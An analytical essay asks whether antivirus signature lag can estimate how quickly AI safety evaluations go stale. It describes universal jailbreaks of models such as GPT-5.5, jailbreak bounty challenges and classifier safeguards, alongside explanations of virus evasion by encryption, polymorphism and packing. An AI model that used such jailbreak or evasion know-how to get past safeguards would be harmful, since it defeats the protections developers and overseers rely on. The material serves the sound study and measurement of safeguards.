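# Antivirus signature lag as evidence for how fast AI safety evaluations lose validity after release

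## What antivirus delay and AI safety evaluations each measure

Antivirus software recognises known malware (software written to do harm) by its signature, a pattern that identifies the malicious file, originally a sequence of bytes. A vendor needs a sample before it can write a signature, so a new virus goes undetected at first. Signature lag is how long a given product takes to detect the virus, counted from the sample's first known appearance. AI developers face a seemingly similar problem. Before releasing a model, they test what it can do and whether its protections against misuse hold, but users keep finding ways around those protections after release. The antivirus record goes back to the 1990s and the AI record only a few years, so the antivirus record might seem useful for estimating how long the results of an AI safety evaluation stay true.

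### A worm and a jailbreak, from first use to fix

ILOVEYOU was an email worm, first reported in Asia on 4 May 2000. It arrived as an attachment that looked like a love letter from someone the recipient knew, and opening it sent copies to everyone in the recipient's Outlook address book. Nextgov's *Delayed response to virus* (2000) reports that the US financial industry's warning centre alerted its members at 3 a.m. Antivirus vendors released new signatures within hours of the worm's discovery, but customers jammed the vendors' websites trying to download them, according to Route Fifty's *Love Bug took a bite out of agencies' e-mail systems* (2000). The Department of Agriculture could not get its update until after 1 p.m., at least ten hours after the 3 a.m. alert. Parts of the Treasury had to distribute the signature files by hand, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*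 (2000), testimony to Congress by the federal government's auditors.

The Defense Department counted at least 14 versions of the worm. Those with new subject lines, such as "Mother's Day" and "Joke", got past the mail filters that agencies had set up against the original. eWeek's *When Windows Caught the LoveBug* recounts that anyone could read and alter the worm's source code, and that vendors had to write a separate signature for each copycat.

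A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets an AI model to do what its developer meant to block. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent six hours developing one against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its protections several times. The Decoder reported that AISI could not check how well the final version worked because of a configuration issue in the deployed system.

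The two cases start and end differently. Criminals or pranksters launched the worm and the public encountered it first, whereas testers built the jailbreak. Agriculture's wait ended when it installed a file, but for GPT-5.5 there is a date for the attack and a series of repairs, with no confirmed time when the attack stopped working.

### Safeguards, classifiers and universal jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse of a model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it and monitor accounts for suspicious use. One common filter is a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a set of safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.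 Classifiers check inputs and outputs in real time, and slower, stronger classifiers review conversations afterwards. Outside researchers can earn up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak, and contractors monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

Of these, the classifier is the most similar to an antivirus scanner, but it learns from examples instead of looking for an exact string.

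Some jailbreaks work for only one or a few prompts. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests with one technique, and that the early "Do Anything Now" prompt for ChatGPT was universal in the broadest sense because users could attach it to almost any forbidden question. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because it expected a would-be weapon maker without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Under that assumption, which Anthropic called uncertain, a jailbreak that yields a single answer matters less.

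### Two kinds of evaluation and what each lets a developer claim

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do without safeguards, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack. A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to get harmful help from the system with its safeguards in place. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls these pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations and uses older models to show why neither can replace the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each scored 70–75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers turned the test questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

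A low capability score lets a developer claim on release day that the model would be of little use to an attacker even if every safeguard failed. Jailbreaks cannot undermine this claim, but better methods of drawing out the model's abilities can. For some years, the claim was the main argument for releasing models. In early 2025, researchers warned in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that models would soon be too capable for this argument and that developers would have to rely on their safeguards to make the case for release.

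OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the release, treats all three models in the family as High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. The only capability limit that still supports the case for release is that, in tests, the two stronger models could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. The rest of the case depends on safeguards.

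Any claim about how well a safeguard works depends on how much attacking it faced. Attackers who try to slip hostile instructions into a model's input succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report. For its 2025 results, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, making about 10,000 test cases, and its safeguards blocked 99.7% of them. The company also drew on a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four obtained answers to all eight, after an estimated minimum of 33 hours of work and an average of 50.

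Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, rather than concluding that nobody could break the system. This forecast is easier to check than most claims about safeguards.

### The inference from antivirus to AI

An evaluation is valid for as long as its stated conclusion is true of the system people are using. The argument that antivirus history tells us how long that lasts has two premises and a conclusion:

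1. A defence that its makers build from known attacks misses new attacks until they update it.
2. Pre-release evaluations use known attacks and a limited search for new ones.
3. Therefore evaluations lose validity after release at a pace like that seen in antivirus.

ILOVEYOU and its copycats support the first premise for signatures, but it holds less strictly for classifiers. Anthropic invited people to try to break its system, a practice called red-teaming, and sorted about 16,000 of their prompts by date. It then generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. With the classifier, the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Both halves came from the same red-teaming, so the later attacks may not have been very new, but a byte pattern would seldom generalise even that far.

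The second premise is a fair description of current practice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) notes that evaluations across the industry mostly use prompts that are synthetic, written by hand, or picked from real traffic for their difficulty. Outside evaluators who get only a short time with a model can find little beyond obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Limited testing can still be large in scale, as when OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

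The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because neither is about pace. Signature lag is the time between a new virus appearing and a product detecting it, so it measures how long a repair takes. An evaluation's conclusion fails at the start of that interval, when someone finds the bypass, and the length of the repair doesn't show how long the defence had held before then. The lag could be six hours whether new viruses appeared once a day or once a decade. According to figures in GAO's testimony, the antivirus industry was identifying 20 to 30 new viruses every day in 2000, and this rate affected how quickly a signature file went out of date at least as much as the vendors' speed did.

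Anthropic's forecast makes the point in numbers. Suppose a public universal jailbreak stays usable for *R* days on average, and the next one appears *G* days after the fix. The share of days on which one is available is then

*R* / (*R* + *G*).

That share is one in ten when *G* is nine times *R*, and one in five when *G* is four times *R*. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. If a jailbreak stays usable for one day, the forecast comes true if the system then holds for four to nine days. If it stays usable for ten days, the system has to hold for 40 to 90 days. Checking the forecast therefore requires knowing *G* as well as *R*.

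### Three quantities

Time to first bypass is the time from release until someone finds a working jailbreak of a stated severity. Measuring it requires the release date, the date of the first success, a fixed standard for what counts as success, and a rough count of the people trying. A public contest provides most of this information. Anthropic's jailbreak challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and produced one universal jailbreak in more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

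Expert testers usually report hours of work instead. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher describes breaking one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needing over seven hours for another model released six months later. The speaker calls this a rough metric. It also doesn't measure calendar time. Fifty hours of skilled work could take one hobbyist a few months of weekends, while a crowd competing for prize money did it in about a week.

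The standard for severity matters just as much, since someone may find a jailbreak that produces one mildly improper answer within minutes of any release. In 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft five-level scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

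Repair time is the time from the discovery of a bypass until the deployed system blocks it. For antivirus software this is signature lag, which the testing laboratory AV-Test measured in the response times it published in 2004. Measuring repair time for AI would require the report date and confirmed fix date of every serious jailbreak, but developers have released only scattered examples. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US government testers found a way to take over the computer session of ChatGPT Agent after its release in July 2025, and that the company fixed it within one business day. That attack combined ordinary software flaws with a hijacking of the model, so it is an imperfect example of a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported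 to xAI in October 2025 and that received only an automated reply. They want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model.

The third quantity is how fast an unchanged defence gets worse against later attacks. The cause is drift, which is change over time in the attacks or requests a detector meets. The measure is the false negative rate, the share of real attacks the detector misses, recalculated on successively newer attacks. Antivirus laboratories have measured this with retrospective tests, in which they stop updating a product and try it on malware that appeared afterwards. The equivalent for AI would be to freeze a safety classifier on release day and run it against each following month's jailbreaks. Running an old collection of jailbreaks against each new model is easier, but it measures how much the models have improved rather than how fast any one defence decays.

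### Wrong on release day, or wrong later

Suppose someone breaks a model 30 days after release, and the developer has changed nothing in the meantime. The same prompt would have worked on the first day. If the developer had concluded from the evaluation that no universal jailbreak existed, that conclusion was always false, and the 30 days measure how long the error stayed hidden. If the developer had concluded that a skilled attacker needs about 50 hours, that may have been true on release day and become false when somebody posted the method online. The same break can therefore show either that a conclusion was wrong at release or that it became wrong later, depending on how the developer worded it.

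With antivirus products, it is usually clear whether a claim was false from the start or became false later. If a product detected every virus in the wild (in real incidents, not only in researchers' collections) on 3 May 2000, the claim that it did so was true that day and became false on 4 May because a new virus had appeared. With AI models, some failures are plainly present at release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty firm 0DIN worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its first day, so any claim that its safeguards stopped all known attacks would have been false from the start.

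Results that were correct at first can also go out of date. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) gives the example of hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary shift until a fixed test set no longer represents it. Change can also make a finding less serious. Anthropic's severity proposal describes a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

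The right remedy depends on whether a result was true at release. *Position* (2026) treats evaluation scores as perishable claims and proposes that each result carry an expiry date, perhaps weeks for crowd-sourced ratings and months for a controlled study. An expiry date helps with results that were true at first. If a result was already false on release day, only a better search beforehand would have helped, and counting its failure as decay makes evaluations seem to age faster than they do.

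To sort failures into the two groups, an investigator would rerun each new attack on the exact system the developer evaluated, and check whether the technique was already available at the time of the evaluation. Outsiders can rarely do the rerun. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine AI providers publish quantitative safety metrics, but that no public mechanism ties those results to the system in service. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek served customers a succession of different systems under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months.

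## How antivirus signatures were made and delivered

Signature lag is the sum of several delays. Someone has to notice the virus and send the vendor a sample. The vendor then has to extract a pattern, check it against clean files and publish an update. Finally, the customer has to install the update.

### From a sample to an installed update

In the early 1990s, antivirus vendors got many of their virus samples from one another and others from customers. *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, a 1994 IBM paper by Kephart, describes an informal international group of virus collectors, many of them in the antivirus business, who shared each new virus very soon after it was discovered. Nothing limits how long it takes vendors to get a first sample, because a virus that infects few machines and does nothing visible can go unreported for months. Signature lag is counted from the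 virus's first known appearance, so it excludes that time.

InformationWeek's *Antivirus Vendors Struggle To Keep Up With Attacks* (2005) reported that criminals were sending custom-made malware to the staff or customers of a single company, which was a particular problem for signature vendors.

Once a sample arrived, an analyst disassembled its machine code into readable instructions and worked out how the virus attached itself to other programs. The analyst then chose a signature of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that occurred in every copy of the virus and seemed unlikely to occur in legitimate programs. According to Kephart, this sometimes took several hours or days, and even the best experts sometimes chose signatures that set off false alarms.

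A false alarm could do more harm than a virus. It might lead someone to delete a working program or give up on antivirus software, and at least one false alarm led to a lawsuit against a major vendor. Vendors therefore checked each new signature against clean files. IBM kept about 20,000 ordinary programs for this purpose, totaling a gigabyte.

According to InformationWeek, Kaspersky Lab in Moscow received the Santy worm by e-mail at 5:07 p.m. on 21 December 2004 and had a signature ready at 5:18. Kaspersky then used about 30 computers to test the signature on various operating systems and check for conflicts with other software, and issued the update at 5:40. Testing and release took 22 minutes, twice as long as analysing the worm and writing the signature. The company's co-founder said few vendors could keep up that pace, so 33 minutes is probably close to a best case for human analysts.

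Delivery used to take far longer. In 1994 a typical vendor sent out updates once a month, so customers would wait an average of about two weeks for protection against a new virus, even if the signature took no time to write. Many customers were using software more than a year out of date. Downloading updates shortened the wait but could create a queue, as the Department of Agriculture found during the ILOVEYOU outbreak.

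Melissa, a virus that spread by e-mail inside Word documents in March 1999, suggests that customers could wait much longer for a cure than analysts took to produce it. Symantec's analysts needed six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* (2000). Datamation's *Close encounters of the virus kind* reports that IT staff at one organisation, Willamette, had the virus sitting mostly inert in their system for about two days before Symantec issued the update that removed it. The two figures may not refer to the same version of the cure, but if they do, most of the wait came after the analysts had finished.

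### A byte pattern and a changed variant

Suppose a virus contains these six bytes, written in hexadecimal:

`3A 7F 10 C4 55 E2`

An analyst picks four bytes of a virus, `7F 10 C4 55`, as its signature, and the scanner finds them in every exact copy. A copycat then inserts the byte `90` between two instructions. On a PC's processor, `90` is an instruction to do nothing.

`3A 7F 10 90 C4 55 E2`

The virus works as before, but the signature no longer matches.

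The analyst could shorten the signature to `C4 55`, which both versions contain. But there are only 65,536 possible pairs of bytes, so a one-megabyte file of random bytes would contain that pair about 16 times. A four-byte pattern would appear by chance about once in four gigabytes, and a 16-byte pattern practically never. Real programs are much more repetitive than random bytes, so accidental matches are more common than these figures suggest. A fuzzy match, which tolerates a few differences, is a compromise. In 1997 IBM found that fuzzy signatures caught about two thirds of new macro viruses (viruses written in the scripting language of a program such as Word), because many were simple variants of old ones.

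Encryption lets a virus writer change every byte at once. A simple method combines each byte with a key using exclusive-or (XOR), and repeating the operation with the same key restores the original byte. A short routine at the front of the virus does this when the virus runs. With the key `01`, the signature bytes become `7E 11 C5 54`, and with `02` they become `7D 12 C6 57`. A one-byte key gives the writer 255 encrypted versions with no extra work.

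IBM found a way around this kind of encryption. If the scanner XORs neighbouring bytes, the key cancels out. `7F` and `10` give `6F`, and so do `7E` and `11`, or `7D` and `12`. After this step, all the disguised versions in the example contain `6F D4 91`, so one pattern can match them all. IBM used a variation that also handled two-byte keys.

Stronger encryption defeats that trick, but the routine that does the decrypting has to stay unencrypted, so an analyst can take the signature from there. A polymorphic virus prevents this by rewriting the routine in each new copy, so two copies may share no byte sequence that could serve as a signature. Antivirus products can run the suspect program in an emulator, a simulated computer, until it decrypts itself, and then scan the result. This is slower than scanning a file, and virus writers can add code that detects the emulator.

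Packing lets people who could not write a polymorphic virus disguise their malware. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine to unpack it in memory. Ordinary software companies use packers too, so a vendor can't simply block every packed file. Running old malware through a new packer produces a file with different bytes in seconds. Unless the scanner can unpack that file, the vendor has to start again with a new sample.

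### When viruses took months to spread

For most of the 1990s, late signatures did limited damage because viruses spread slowly. IBM collected six years of virus incident reports from several hundred thousand PCs at large organisations. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that three to four new viruses were appearing each day, but that under 10% of the thousands of known viruses had ever caused an incident on those PCs. Ten viruses accounted for more than two thirds of the incidents in the latest year. Most new viruses therefore created work for analysts but threatened few customers.

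Even successful viruses took months or years to become widespread. IBM first saw the Form virus in the spring of 1990. Its prevalence took more than a year to start rising significantly, and it became the most common virus in the world before levelling off by the end of 1994. In 1997 IBM's researchers judged that virus writers and defenders were roughly in balance, since typically a virus needed several months to spread around the world and users received updates on about the same timescale.

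A simple model from epidemiology explains why the comparison between those two times matters. Suppose each infected machine infects others at an average rate *b*, and people find and clean infected machines at a rate *d*. A machine then stays infected for an average time of 1/*d*, and early in an outbreak it infects

*b* / *d*

others. If this number is below one, the virus dies out. If it is above one, the virus can spread until it reaches an equilibrium. For example, a virus that moves to one new machine every 30 days will die out if people clean infected machines after 20 days on average, but it can spread if they take 40.

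A new signature raises *d* only where people install and use it. White and colleagues found that even older antivirus programs detected all the common viruses, yet those viruses kept circulating. They attributed the biggest change of the period, a steep fall in viruses that infect program files, to Windows rather than antivirus software. Windows often would not start on a machine with such a virus, so users had to remove it whether or not they knew what it was. Faster signatures would probably have made little difference to the worldwide problem in 1995.

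Organisations could also raise *d* without a new signature. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) suggests that well-protected businesses had so few infected machines because staff who found an infected machine also checked the machines around it.

IBM's researchers were less successful at predicting the number of viruses. In 1994 Kephart fitted an exponential curve to the count that predicted about 10 million viruses by January 2000, but warned readers to treat the extrapolation very sceptically. A year later Kephart and two colleagues found that the number of new viruses per day was rising only gradually, and wrote that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records." The actual count in May 2000 was about 53,000, according to GAO. Kephart also warned, correctly, that networks would let viruses spread far faster than vendors could distribute updates.

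### Worms that spread faster than updates

Melissa and ILOVEYOU e-mailed themselves to contacts in the victim's address book, so they could spread as fast as people opened their e-mail. Code Red and Slammer spread without any action by users. Each infected machine sent probes to internet addresses, largely at random, and took over any server it found with a particular software flaw.

The figures for Melissa come from *Information Security*, Rhodes's 1999 testimony for GAO. The Code Red figures come from the internet measurement group CAIDA, and the Slammer figures come from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

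| Malware | First day | Measured spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melissa | 26 March 1999 | More than 100,000 computers by the third day after the first confirmed reports |
| ILOVEYOU | 4 May 2000 | Reports involving more than 420,000 internet hosts by 6 p.m. US Eastern time that day |
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | More than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | More than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes |

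The counts aren't strictly comparable. Melissa started on a Friday, so the weekend slowed its spread, and the ILOVEYOU total may include machines at affected sites that the worm never infected. But these details can't explain such large differences in speed.

Early in an outbreak the number of infected machines grows exponentially. If it doubles every *D* minutes and the repair takes *R* minutes, then by the time the repair arrives the number has grown by a factor of

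2^(*R*/*D*).

A worm's growth slows as it runs out of new machines to infect. Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, growing about 130-fold in a minute, and it infected nearly every machine it could within ten minutes. Symantec took six hours to produce a fix for Melissa, but most of that weekend's spread came later. The same repair time can therefore prevent most of the harm in one outbreak and none of it in another.

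In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one. In the most favourable version, every machine received a signature at the same moment and blocked the worm from then on. Defenders then had to react within two hours to keep infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines over 24 hours. A worm that probed ten times as fast left them 18 minutes, and one that probed a hundred times as fast left two minutes.

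In the same simulations, defenders had two hours to react to the Code Red-like worm if they filtered by signature, but only 20 minutes if they blocked the addresses of infected machines. Blocking addresses left less time because defenders had to identify each infected machine separately, whereas one signature stops every identical copy. If extreme polymorphism made each copy look different, defenders would need a signature per machine, and filtering by signature would work no better than blocking addresses. The available time could therefore fall to 20 minutes even if the worm spread no faster.

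A fast repair was also of limited use if it did not reach everyone. When the researchers assumed that only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, a worm making 100 probes a second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, even if the providers reacted in less than a second. The worm spread through the few routes that those providers did not cover.

Code Red and Slammer show how much time defenders had to respond, but they are poor examples of signature lag. *Open Problems in Computer Virus Research*, from IBM's antivirus group, notes that a worm may never be a file on disk, which is where almost all antivirus technology looked. The lasting remedy for Code Red was a software patch, and 16 days passed before most of the affected machines had it.

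### IBM's automated immune system

IBM started preparing for fast-spreading viruses years before they arrived. Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses* says that IBM researcher David Chess proposed an automatic "immune system" in 1991. The aim was to automate the analysis and distribution work that people did. Steve White, a senior manager at IBM's research centre, says in *The Hot Zone* that human analysis and distribution were "orders of magnitude too slow" for viruses that could cross the world within hours or minutes.

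The volume of new malware was a second reason. *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (Enterprise Systems Journal, 1999) reported up to ten new viruses a day. By 2005 Kaspersky was receiving 200 to 300 malware samples a day, although several samples can belong to one virus.

The system automated each step of the process. Antivirus software on a PC flagged a suspicious program and sent an encrypted copy to the company's administrator, who could check it for confidential data before passing it on. In IBM's laboratory, the system ran the virus on an emulator or an isolated machine and got it to infect decoy programs. It compared each decoy before and after infection to find the bytes that the virus had added, then compared the infected decoys with one another to find which of those bytes stayed the same. It discarded areas that held data, because these vary more than instructions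 do, and chose the sequence of 16 to 24 bytes that it estimated was least likely to occur in clean programs. It then tested the signature on the decoys and on IBM's collection of clean files.

In 1997 the prototype typically took less than two minutes to do all this for a virus that infected program files, and about five minutes for a macro virus. IBM estimated that an organisation could then update 1,000 PCs in less than half an hour. Symantec licensed the technology and released the first commercial product to use it in October 2000.

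The version for customers was slower than the prototype, but it could produce a cure for Melissa in 40 minutes, according to MIT Technology Review, compared with the analysts' six hours. The engineers found that handling the volume of samples was harder than analysing viruses. During an epidemic, customers could send in a thousand times as many samples as usual, so IBM built gateways that compared each incoming file with those already analysed. If the file was known, the gateway could send back the cure without involving the analysis centre.

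Automation shortened the lag most for familiar kinds of virus. Bussa notes that the system passed a sample to a human analyst whenever a step failed, and that IBM still had work to do on polymorphic viruses. A repair for a new kind of virus could therefore still take hours or days, even when the typical repair took minutes. An average lag would not show this difference.

### Heuristics and cloud lookup

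Even a repair that took 40 minutes would have come half an hour too late to stop Slammer. The alternative was heuristic detection, which aims to catch new malware without waiting for a sample by looking for features that many viruses share instead of a pattern from one known virus. Some heuristics examine a program's code, while others monitor what the program does when it runs and block suspicious behaviour.

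In the 1990s, IBM was already using hand-designed heuristics and classifiers that, like today's AI safety classifiers, learned from examples. One classifier gave weights to about 1,000 short byte sequences and flagged a file when the weighted total passed a threshold. In early tests it detected about 85% of viruses that had not been in its training data, though IBM expected to accept a lower detection rate to reduce false alarms. After its release in 1994, another classifier caught about 75% of new viruses that infected the startup area of a disk.

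The signature lag is zero for a new virus that a heuristic catches, but customers must wait for an update if the heuristic misses it. Virus writers can buy the same antivirus products as their targets and adjust their code until none of them detects it. Eugene Kaspersky told InformationWeek that an experienced attacker could write malware that most or all antivirus programs would miss. How much heuristics help is therefore something to measure with retrospective tests.

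Cloud lookup made delivery faster. From the late 2000s, vendors increasingly had their products send a short fingerprint of an unfamiliar file to a central server, which replied with what the vendor knew about it. As soon as the vendor marked a file as malicious, every connected customer's product could recognize it without downloading and installing an update. The vendor still had to notice and identify the malware, and an exact fingerprint stops matching if even one byte of the file changes. Some services therefore also treated a file as suspicious if almost nobody else had it.

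A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has much the same advantage, because an updated filter can protect every conversation at once. Most of the delay comes from noticing a jailbreak, finding a fix and checking that the fix doesn't block legitimate requests. Antivirus figures that include the weeks customers took to install an update would overstate this delay.

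## How long antivirus products took to detect new malware

Published averages for signature lag range from less than two hours to 48 days. Some products were faster than others, but much of the range comes from which malware the researchers chose, when they started measuring and how they treated samples that a product never detected.

### Hours for outbreak worms

In early 2004 AV-Test, then a research group at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, measured how long the vendors of 23 antivirus products took to respond to four new worms: Dumaru.Y, MyDoom.A, Bagle.A and Bagle.B. It measured the time from when MessageLabs, a company that filtered e-mail for viruses, first spotted each worm to when the vendor released a working signature to the public. AV-Test's scripts checked the vendors' servers for new signature files every five minutes.

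Datamation published each product's average detection time. Kaspersky was the fastest at 6 hours 51 minutes, and InoculateIT-VET was the slowest at 29 hours 45 minutes. The median for the 23 products was 12 hours 17 minutes. McAfee and Symantec, two of the best-known names, both took more than 26 hours.

Two scoring rules affected these averages. AV-Test entered a lag of zero if a product's heuristics caught a worm without an update. VirusBuster averaged 8 hours 45 minutes over the four worms, but it caught one of them heuristically, so its average for the three that needed a signature was 11 hours 40 minutes. The other rule understated A2's lag. A2 still had no signature for Bagle.B when the test ended after three days, but AV-Test entered 35 hours, less than half the time elapsed.

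AV-Test ran another round of tests in 2005, using variants from the year's 16 largest Windows worm outbreaks. *Re* (Shkesters, 2005), a message to a security mailing list, reproduced a Washington Post blog entry that grouped 19 products by response time in two-hour bands. Kaspersky now averaged less than two hours, and the median product took between four and six. Symantec had improved from 27 hours to between 10 and 12. Vendors had probably become faster, but the two rounds used different worms. Several of the 2005 worms were probably easier to catch because they belonged to families that vendors already knew, such as Bagle and Mydoom.

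All these figures are for emergencies. AV-Test found that many major vendors scheduled regular updates only once or twice a week, although they sometimes posted a signature very quickly in special cases. With weekly updates, a finished signature waits an average of three and a half days for release. Malware that caused no alarm could therefore go undetected for days even if an analyst wrote a signature for it immediately.

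### Days or months for everyday malware

In 2010, the testing company NSS Labs tried ten antivirus products on malware from malicious websites. Most took more than 45 hours on average to detect it, according to Krebs on Security (2010). That is over three times the middle figure from AV-Test's 2004 round.

In the same year, Cyveillance, a company that sold intelligence about online threats, tested 13 products over 30 days. iTnews' *Antivirus programs only detect 18% of zero-day malware* reports that, on average, the products detected 18% of the samples at first, 45.7% on day 8, 56.6% on day 15, 60.3% on day 22 and 61.7% on day 30. F-Secure had the best initial result, at 27%.

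Several later studies used VirusTotal, an online service that scans a file with dozens of vendors' detection engines. The security company Lastline tracked hundreds of thousands of samples on 47 engines from May 2013 to May 2014. Paganini (2014) reports in *AV alone is not enough to protect PC from zero-day malware* that, on average, 51% of these engines detected a new sample on the first day and 61% did so after two weeks. Morath (2024) found in *Malware Detection and Signature Propagation*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, that detections reached about 60% within 24 hours and then rose slowly to a peak of 74% on day 20.

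Carbon Black, which sold intrusion-prevention software, used VirusTotal to test 43 antivirus products on 84 randomly chosen malware samples. According to HITB's *Study*, a product that had not detected a sample within six days of another vendor's first detection would probably still miss it on day 30.

Starting in January 2014, Damballa, which sold a system for finding infections that antivirus software had missed, tested four leading antivirus products on tens of thousands of suspicious files. *'Zero days' last up to six months for some malware* (CIO) reports that the products missed 70% of the malware after one hour, 34% after 24 hours, 28% after a week and 7% after a month, and took six months to detect all of it. *New Malware Too Often Escapes Antivirus Detection* (Kerner, 2015) puts the share missed after 24 hours at 66%. The two 24-hour figures add up to 100%, so one article probably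 reports the share detected as the share missed.

In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian studied 7,220 malware samples that a security company had collected over the year to November 2007. They used a year of weekly McAfee signature files to find when McAfee first detected each sample. McAfee detected 5,147 of them during the year, on average about 48 days after the sample first turned up.

Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, in *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, collected 28,875 samples, most of them between August 2017 and December 2018. They had no precise dates for 10,000 Linux and Android programs, so they timed only Windows programs and web pages. They selected the samples that were new to VirusTotal and resubmitted them daily for 30 days, forcing a new scan with updated signatures each time. Fewer than half of the Windows programs were detected by any product on the day of collection.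 Among programs from a worldwide collection, the share detected by at least one product rose to 55% by day 4, 65% by day 23 and 100% by day 29.

| Study | Reported by | Products | Malware | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV-Test, 2004 | Datamation | 23 | 4 outbreak worms | Averages from 6:51 to 29:45 hours |
| AV-Test, 2005 | Shkesters | 19 | Variants from 16 worm outbreaks | Averages from under 2 hours to 18–20 hours |
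| University of Michigan, 2006–07 | Oberheide and colleagues | McAfee only | 7,220 samples | Average of 48 days for the 71% that it detected |
| NSS Labs, 2010 | Krebs on Security | 10 | Malware from websites | Averages above 45 hours for most products |
| Cyveillance, 2010 | iTnews | 13 | 1,708 files | 18% at first, 45.7% on day 8, 61.7% on day 30 |
| Carbon Black | HITB | 43 | 84 samples | Misses after six days usually remained on day 30 |
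| Lastline, 2013–14 | Paganini | 47 | Hundreds of thousands of samples | 51% on the first day, 61% after two weeks |
| Damballa, 2014 | CIO | 4 | Tens of thousands of files | 30% after an hour, 72% after a week, 93% after a month |
| VirusTotal rescans, 2017–18 | Botacin and colleagues | All on VirusTotal | New Windows programs, worldwide | At least one product detected under 50% on day 0, 55% by day 4, 65% by day 23 |
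| Air Force thesis, 2024 | Morath | Engines on VirusTotal | Malware samples | About 60% within 24 hours, 74% on day 20 |

### A fast rise and a long tail

Most of the studies that followed samples over time found that detection rose quickly at first and then slowed, with some samples still undetected after weeks or months.

Cyveillance's figures show how sharply it slows. Suppose that every undetected sample had the same chance *p* of detection each day. The share still undetected after *t* days would then be

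*u*(*t*) = *u*(0) × (1 − *p*)^*t*.

The products Cyveillance tested missed 82% of the samples at first and 54.3% on day 8, which gives a *p* of about 5%. At that rate they would have missed about 17% on day 30, but they missed 38.3%. Between day 22 and day 30 their detection rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points, or about one in 28 of the samples they had still been missing.

Vendors detected some samples almost immediately but made little progress on the rest, so the samples did not all have the same chance of being detected. Botacin and colleagues saw a similar slowdown after day 4. They suggest that some malware is harder to detect or that vendors' methods cannot keep up with the volume, and they suspect that the late detections depend on human analysts.

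Carbon Black's six-day result fits the Cyveillance figures fairly well, since about 70% of what Cyveillance's products missed on day 8 was still undetected on day 30. It fits Damballa's much less well, since the share missed there fell by three quarters, from 28% after a week to 7% after a month. Carbon Black's experiment covered only 30 days, and Damballa found many later detections, so there is reason to doubt the headline on the Carbon Black story, which said that a product that misses malware for six days never detects it.

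In Lastline's study, most engines missed the hardest 1% of samples for months, and no engine ever detected some of them. After a year, a tenth of the engines still missed certain samples. No engine caught all the new samples on even one day of the year.

The average lag is a poor summary when some samples take far longer to detect than the rest. If a product detects 60 of 100 samples after one day and another 20 after ten days, the average lag for those 80 is 3.25 days. If it detects the remaining 20 after 180 days, the average for all 100 is 38.6 days. If it never detects them, the average for all 100 is undefined.

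The 48-day average for McAfee leaves out the 2,073 samples, 29% of the total, that McAfee had not detected by the end of the year. Some of these had appeared only in the last few weeks, so McAfee had little time to detect them. Including them would raise the average, but nobody can tell by how much. An average repair time for jailbreaks would mislead in the same way if it covered only jailbreaks that developers had fixed.

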